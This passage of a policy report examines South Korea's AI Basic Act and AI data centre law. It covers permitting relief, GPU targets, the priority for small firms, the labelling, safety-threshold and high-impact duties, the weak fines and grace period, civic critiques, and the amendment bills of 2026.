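- **One application.** A developer applies to the Minister of Science and ICT for all the main approvals together, including the building permit, the power-grid assessment and the consultation on energy use. The agencies responsible for each approval still review their own part.
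- **Time limits.** An agency that wants to refuse must do so within the review period set by the relevant law, which is 150 days for the grid assessment and 90 days for the energy consultation. If it has not refused by then, the law treats the approval as complete on the following day.
- **Relief from grid assessments.** Some AI data centres outside the capital region do not need the assessment at all.

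The time limits shift the burden of delay from the developer to the agency. Under the old procedure, an understaffed agency could leave an application waiting while the developer paid for idle land. From 2027, the same agency will have to find a reason to refuse in time or accept a project it has not finished examining. Some agencies may respond by refusing difficult applications early, which would defeat the purpose of the limits.

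Accounts of the grid exemption differ. Shin & Kim's summary applies it to all new and expanded AI data centres outside the capital region. The Ministry's later description, in Asia Business Daily's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act*, limits it to centres below a certain scale and existing data centres converted for AI. On that account, a new centre would qualify only if it were large enough to count as an AI data centre but small enough to be exempt. The largest projects, which put the most strain on the grid, would still need the assessment.

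The exemption is meant to draw data centres away from the area around Seoul. The AI Master Plan had recommended applying the assessment differently by region for this purpose, while putting grid stability first. Bizhankook criticises the new law for leaving only minimal safeguards, a criticism that applies most strongly to the exemption. A province may generate plenty of electricity but lack the local lines to deliver it to a particular site, and an advance assessment can identify such problems. Elsewhere in the bill, the Assembly's judiciary committee removed a clause that would have let data centres outside the capital region buy power directly from gas-fired plants, because it was concerned about the burden on the national grid. The bill still allowed direct purchases from renewable generators.

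The law also relaxes rules on lifts, car parks and artworks that were designed for buildings occupied mainly by people, not servers. It does not relax the rules for running a data centre. Shin & Kim's *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 지원을 위한 범부처 종합 지원 TF 본격 가동* (2026) notes that operators must still meet existing duties on information security and disaster management, and suggests that the government review whether these duties suit AI facilities.

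### Targets for computing power

The government's ambitions have grown since the Assembly passed the law. Shin & Kim's *AI 데이터센터 국가 전략 산업화를 위한 'AI 데이터센터 얼라이언스' 본격 가동* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the government announced a strategy for 18.4 gigawatts of AI data centres. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A task force of several ministries began monthly meetings in July to find land, power, water and finance for the projects. Most of the money is supposed to come from private investors. Financial News reports a plan to attract about 100 trillion won of private investment over five years to new industries, including data centres and power grids.

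The state's own target is smaller and easier to check. The AI Master Plan requires the Ministry to obtain at least 50,000 advanced GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models, by the end of 2028. The plan's background section gives 2030 for the same number, but the deadline in its recommendation to the Ministry is 2028.

Progress is harder to measure. The Ministry was due to survey the country's existing GPUs by June 2026, so the planners evidently lacked a full national count when they set the target. The Ministry has until the end of December to decide how to allocate the GPUs the government has obtained, including its earlier stock. Even if the total reaches 50,000, access will be hard to judge unless the Ministry publishes who gets to use the chips and for how long.

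### Should small firms come first?

Article 17 requires the government to give small and medium-sized enterprises priority in support measures under the Act, which affects choices such as how to share out scarce computing time. The article does not reserve a fixed part of the budget for them.

The AI Master Plan gives a good reason for the rule. Small manufacturers struggle to get their own GPUs, have little experience with cloud computing and cannot easily bear the initial costs and risks of adopting AI, so the plan called for a voucher scheme for them in 2026. Large companies are more likely to buy useful AI without help, so subsidising them may only replace money they would have spent anyway. Small firms also face the cost of complying with the Act. Alongside its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised to seek a budget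 for companies' certification and impact assessments.

ITIF accepts that small firms create jobs and help spread digital technology, but it wants the Assembly to delete the priority for them and support firms of every size according to their strengths. Small firms would experiment, while large ones would fund expensive research and sell the results worldwide. ITIF points out that large companies make most of the investment in AI, and warns that without their scale and export networks, a start-up's invention may never reach foreign markets.

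The disagreement is partly about what South Korea lacks. If the main problem is that too few businesses use AI, public money should go to firms like the parts supplier that has never tried it. But if South Korean AI companies are too small to compete abroad, spreading the money thinly could make that problem worse. Suppose the Ministry had 1,000 GPUs to lend for training a large model. Giving ten small firms 100 each would respect the priority for smaller firms, but perhaps none of them could then train a model that anyone abroad would buy. ITIF's case is strong for this kind of computing support but much weaker for vouchers, because a large firm's scale is a reason it needs less help.

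Article 17's priority for small companies has so far not kept the state from backing large projects. Few small companies can build a data centre, so most of the direct relief under the AI Data Centre Special Act will probably go to large ones. Article 17 does not prevent this, because it applies to support under the Framework Act and the data centre relief comes from a separate law.

In February 2025, the small-business ministry's *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (중소벤처기업부, 2025) proposed raising South Korea from 12th to fifth in an international ranking of AI use by small firms by 2027. It also aimed for five AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, where there had been none. Meeting these targets would not by itself show that the policy had worked, because South Korea could climb the ranking if other countries slipped, and growing investor enthusiasm for AI could produce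 five unicorns without any help from Article 17.

Spending records would be more useful if they showed how the 10.1 trillion won was divided by firm size and how ministries had scored the applications they rejected. If large companies with better proposals regularly lost to small ones, ITIF would be right that the priority misallocates money. For the vouchers, the small-business ministry could compare manufacturers that received one with similar firms that narrowly missed out, and check a year after the money ended which of them were still paying for AI themselves. If the two groups differed little, the case for putting small firms first would be much weaker.

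## Duties on AI businesses and the dispute over their strictness

Chapter IV of the Act moves from supporting AI businesses to regulating them, but its first four articles impose very little on them. Article 27 provides for national AI ethics principles. The Ministry and a state research institute, the Korea Information Society Development Institute, began work on them in December 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). Article 28 lets private organisations set up their own ethics committees. Article 29 covers government measures to build trust in AI, and Article 30 covers support for testing and certification.

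The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, had urged the government to be careful about turning ethical principles into law and not to require outside certification. The Act largely matches these requests, since companies are not fined for lacking an ethics committee or a certificate. The binding duties start at Article 31.

### What the binding duties require

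The Act places most of these duties on "AI business operators" without distinguishing developers from service providers. The table's second column, based on Park's comparison, shows how the Ministry's rules and guidelines divide the duties between them.

| Duty | Who | Trigger | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, Art. 31(1) | Service providers | A product or service uses high-impact or generative AI | Tell users in advance |
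| Labelling, Art. 31(2)–(3) | Service providers | Generative AI produces output, or an AI system produces realistic sound, images or video | Mark the output as AI-generated |
| Safety, Art. 32 | Developers | Training used at least 10²⁶ operations, and the system meets two further tests | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents, report to the Ministry |
| Confirmation, Art. 33 | Developers | They supply AI or products using it | Check in advance whether it is high-impact; they may ask the Ministry |
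| Management, Art. 34 | Both | They supply high-impact AI | Plan for risks, explanations and user protection; provide human oversight; keep records |
| Impact assessment, Art. 35 | Service providers | A product or service uses high-impact AI | Try to assess effects on basic rights in advance |
| Domestic representative, Art. 36 | Both, if foreign | They have no address or office in South Korea and meet a threshold | Appoint a representative there |

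Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives the thresholds for foreign companies in the final Enforcement Decree. A company needs a representative if any one of these applies:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million).
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
- It averaged more than a million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
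- The Ministry has fined it for disobeying an order under the Act.

The user threshold counts only people in South Korea, but the revenue thresholds apparently include sales elsewhere. A mid-sized American AI company with only a few Korean customers could therefore need a representative.

### How labelling works

The rules on labels depend on where people see the output. If a phone app turns a selfie into a cartoon, a logo on the app's screen is enough while the picture stays in the app. Once the user can download it, the file itself needs a mark. If only software can read the mark, the app must also give at least one visible or audible notice. For a deepfake, such as a realistic video of a politician, the decree requires a mark that people can clearly recognise. Artistic works can carry the notice in a way that doesn't spoil them. Companies don't need to give notice or add labels where the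 use of AI is obvious or where they use it only for internal work.

The duty applies only to the company that supplies the tool. According to Shin & Kim, for example, a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is a user and has no duties under the Act. If the YouTuber crops out Sora's logo, the Act does not require them to put it back. Park considers this a serious gap, because users make most deepfakes.

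### Whether any model meets the safety threshold

The threshold of 10²⁶ refers to the total number of basic calculations used to train a system. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it.

In September 2025 the Ministry held that no model anywhere had reached the threshold, though it expected some to do so soon, Asia Business Daily reported. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which Park cites as of March 2026, suggest that two models already public in September 2025 had reached it: xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 3.8 × 10²⁶. Park calls such figures speculative, but the estimate for GPT-4.5 would have to be almost four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. He adds that no South Korean model had reached it.

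A model that passes the computing threshold is subject to Article 32 only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A developer could concede that its model passes the threshold but argue that it does not pose such risks. It is unclear whether the Ministry has decided that any model meets all three criteria.

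### Managing high-impact AI

A company that builds a tool for approving loans must first check whether the tool is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry if it isn't sure. The draft decree gave the Ministry 30 days to answer, according to Asia Business Daily. If the tool is high-impact, the developer prepares the basis for explaining its results and an overview of its training data, while the service provider writes and carries out the explanation plan. Both need a risk plan and arrangements for human oversight. They must keep records for five years and publish the main points of their plans, with contact details for the people in charge of oversight, though they can leave out trade secrets.

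Article 34 requires explanations only "to the extent technically feasible". AJP reports that industry groups consider the Act's right to explanation largely symbolic, because only a few companies in the world can interpret how complex AI reasons. That objection confuses explaining how a model works internally with explaining what information it used. A bank that does not understand its model's internal workings may still be able to tell a customer that the model used income, debts and missed payments, which is much of what the customer needs to spot a mistake.

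The duty to assess a tool's impact on basic rights is weaker still, because companies only have to try to carry out the assessment. Their incentive is commercial, since public bodies must give priority consideration to assessed products.

For now, these duties affect very few companies. According to AJP, the government says that only vehicles at Level 4 or above, which can drive themselves without a person ready to take over, currently count as high-impact.

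### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40, the Ministry can investigate a company it suspects of breaking its duties, order it to correct the problem and, according to Cooley, suspend a service that threatens safety. Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failing to tell users in advance about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, or disobeying an order. The Ministry could therefore fine a company that leaves out a label or has no risk plan only if the company ignored an order to correct the problem.

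Article 42, the Act's criminal provision, applies to people who leak or misuse secrets they learn through official work, not to companies that neglect these duties. Park groups it with the rules on public bodies.

The Ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026. The duties already apply, but during this period the Ministry will generally not investigate, issue corrective orders or impose fines. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists the exceptions as deaths, human rights violations and national damage.

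### The Ministry's case for guidance first

The Ministry's best argument is that companies had no time to prepare, because the final rules came out only as the Act took effect. Item 34 of the National AI Action Plan concedes that developers should have had time to invest in safety between the final rules and the start date. The National AI Strategy Committee considered delaying the Act, but settled for amending it later because a delay needed the Assembly's agreement.

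The grace period gives companies most of the benefit of a delay without requiring a vote, and the Ministry can still intervene after a death. Guidance also suits small firms, which had complained that they did not understand the Act and were not ready for it. A start-up that accidentally mislabels images will probably learn more from a phone call than from a fine. The Korea AI and Software Industry Association runs a help desk for such questions, according to the advice for American companies in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

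Under this policy, companies that comply early pay for labels and records while competitors wait. The Ministry's restraint does not bind the courts, so a judge in a compensation case could still find that a company had broken the Act. The National Human Rights Commission objected in September 2025 to postponing the rules, and the grace period postpones much of their effect.

### Do the duties track risk?

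ITIF objects more to the kind of duties the act imposes than to the level of its penalties. It argues that labels, computing thresholds and reports on process are imprecise ways to regulate AI, and that the government should judge AI by how it performs.

The computing threshold is the easiest provision to criticize. Park points out that recent models gain much of their ability from computation they do while answering, which a threshold for training doesn't count. The decree's extra tests can exempt a huge model that is harmless, but they can't bring a smaller, dangerous model under the rules. To do that, the government would need a way to designate models by what they can do.

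The paperwork is open to a similar objection. Park lists 23 items in the guideline on high-impact AI, and they are much the same for a train and for a recruitment tool. Passengers need to know that someone has tested the train and logged its failures, while job applicants need to know how the tool scores them. The guideline assigns 19 of the items even to a company that only resells the recruitment tool and never meets an applicant. Park writes that such a company has to imagine how customers might use the product and then assess those uses. Developers who release a model for anyone to download may not know which companies they are supposed to inform and train.

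CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, made a related complaint about the draft decree. It wanted separate duties for those who build AI and those who put it into a service, and a definition of "user" limited to the product's final recipient.

These criticisms are convincing about who should do the work, but less convincing about whether it is needed. Judging a recruitment tool by its performance would mean checking, for instance, how often it wrongly rejects qualified women compared with qualified men. Someone would have to collect those numbers, keep them and show them to a regulator. ITIF's approach would replace some paperwork with more useful paperwork, but would not necessarily reduce the burden.

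The value of labels is harder to judge. They do little for someone who asked a chatbot for a picture and knows where it came from. They might help the next person who sees it, if the label survives copying and editing. The Ministry could test this by tracking labelled images through popular platforms. If most lost their labels within a few reposts, working with the platforms on detection, as Park proposes, would make more sense than insisting on a visible logo.

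### What affected people lack

Four civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and the Institute for Digital Rights, wanted the Act to be closer to the EU's law and to ban some uses of AI outright, but it bans none. In January 2026 the groups said in a statement that the Act ignored citizens' safety and human rights.

The critics' strongest point is that the Act does little for the people about whom AI makes decisions. Businesses owe notice and protection plans to "users", which the Ministry takes to mean the hospital or employer that bought the system. The only duty on businesses that concerns affected persons is the impact assessment, and companies only have to try to do one. Article 3 sets out the basic principle that affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation where that is technically and reasonably possible. But Article 43 sets no fine for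 ignoring this principle, and under the Ministry's reading the hospital does not have an operator's duties. A patient whom an AI system places too low on a waiting list could cite Article 3 but would have no practical way under the Act to make the hospital explain the decision.

The same problem arises in welfare. Decisions about eligibility for public services are on the high-impact list, but the guideline covers only certain fully automated ones, so a family refused a benefit may lose the Act's protection because an official approved the automated decision. APC (2025) found that South Korean public bodies were using chatbots, security monitoring and automated administration without integrated management or clear guidelines. Yang describes the Act as a mixture of the European approach, which stresses basic rights, and an American approach, which promotes industry, and says it leans toward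 the latter.

Bizhankook describes a split over this exclusion. Some people would count AI as high-impact only if no human takes part in the final decision, while others would include any algorithm that could violate basic rights. Which view is more sensible depends on what the human does. A recruiter who overturns one in five of a tool's rejections is using it mostly for advice, but one who approves 500 rejections in an afternoon and changes none has in effect left the decision to the tool. The Ministry could ask companies how often reviewers overturn an AI tool's decisions, not only whether a human is involved.

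The sanctions are also weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or 0.003 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in 1 trillion won, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices. Suspension orders are enforced by the same fine. A service that brings in 10 billion won a year earns 30 million won in little more than a day, so its owner could find it cheaper to ignore the order, unless the Ministry could keep fining it. Min had already criticised the draft decree as weak in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

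Park wants a lighter law than the civic groups do, but he agrees with them about whom it should protect. Item 34 of the National AI Action Plan reflects the same view. It directs the Ministry to prepare amendments that replace "user" with "affected person" and divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and the organisations that use AI.

The civic groups and Park disagree about how far to regulate those organisations. The civic groups want hospitals and employers to have duties. Park would start with public bodies, which must carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027 under the separate law on AI in public administration, and leave most other cases to the laws of each sector. His approach works if those laws already give people a remedy. Following job applicants who challenge an automated rejection under the Personal Information Protection Act would show how many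 get a useful explanation or a new decision. If few did, leaving employers to existing law would be hard to defend.

### Evidence from 2026

The first year has produced little evidence on whether the duties work. ZDNet Korea reported on 31 March that weekly consultations at the help desk had fallen by two-thirds. Companies may have found their answers, or they may have stopped worrying once they knew that fines would not come soon. In July, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that industry was still concerned about the criteria for high-impact AI, which suggests that some questions remained.

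It is unclear how many companies have asked the Ministry to confirm whether their AI is high-impact, or whether any case has been serious enough for an investigation. A lack of fines in 2026 would reveal very little, because the Ministry had promised not to impose them. The confirmation requests would reveal more if the Ministry published its answers without company names. Other firms could then see which systems it considers high-impact, and critics could check whether a token human reviewer was enough to escape the duties.

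### The reform group and the competing bills

The Ministry began revising the Act soon after it took effect. In late March 2026 it set up a group of 50 people, with separate sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September, a drafting team that includes the section heads began turning the group's discussions into legal text. The team is also considering newer subjects, such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and AI in robots and other machines. An official at the agency supporting the work told ZDNet Korea that the team might write two or more versions of an article if opinions on it were sharply divided. This would show where people disagreed but leave the hardest choices to the Ministry or the Assembly.

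The Assembly had passed the Act by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, but members did not agree on its details. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, they introduced nine amendment bills, according to An Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The table shows seven of them.

| Sponsor | Party | Proposal | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Democratic | Make businesses set limits on what AI agents may do and manage security risks | Stricter |
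| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic | State that developers may train AI on non-personal data | Looser |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic | Exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labels | Looser |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI | Stricter |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | Have developers add machine-readable marks and service providers add visible ones | Reallocates duties |
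| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive | Treat AI that strongly influences job placement, work allocation or personnel decisions as high-impact | Stricter |
| Kim Sung-won | People Power | Let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety | Stricter |

Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups that the Act treats as vulnerable to AI. Democratic Party members propose both tighter security and fewer labels, so the two largest parties do not divide neatly into one that wants more regulation and one that wants less.

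Several of the bills are compatible. The Assembly could exempt colour correction from labelling and still regulate software that assigns shifts to delivery drivers. Kim Sung-won's bill could address part of the industry's complaint about computing thresholds if officials designated models by their dangers rather than their size. But it would give officials more discretion, which companies may dislike more than a fixed threshold.

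A separate bill of 2 September comes closest to what the civic groups want. ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reports that Cha Ji-ho and 11 other members proposed rights to have AI decisions explained and reviewed, to object to them and to seek redress. The bill would also create a body that could investigate violations and order corrections. Because the committee decided in November that ministries should normally amend existing laws first, the government may prefer to add some of these rights to the Act instead.

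One amendment backed by the Ministry did move forward in October. According to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026), it requires publicly funded projects to supply their AI training data to a central platform, much as the National AI Action Plan had recommended. The amendment concerns data policy and does not change the disputed duties.

The Ministry planned to pursue its wider reform in the fourth quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it had sent the Assembly a bill on the duties by early December. The grace period can end as early as 22 January 2027. If it ends before the Assembly amends the Act, the Ministry will have to enforce protections for "users" that the National AI Action Plan would give to someone else. If the Ministry extends it, companies will have longer to prepare, but people whose harms aren't covered by the grace period's exceptions will wait longer for enforcement.
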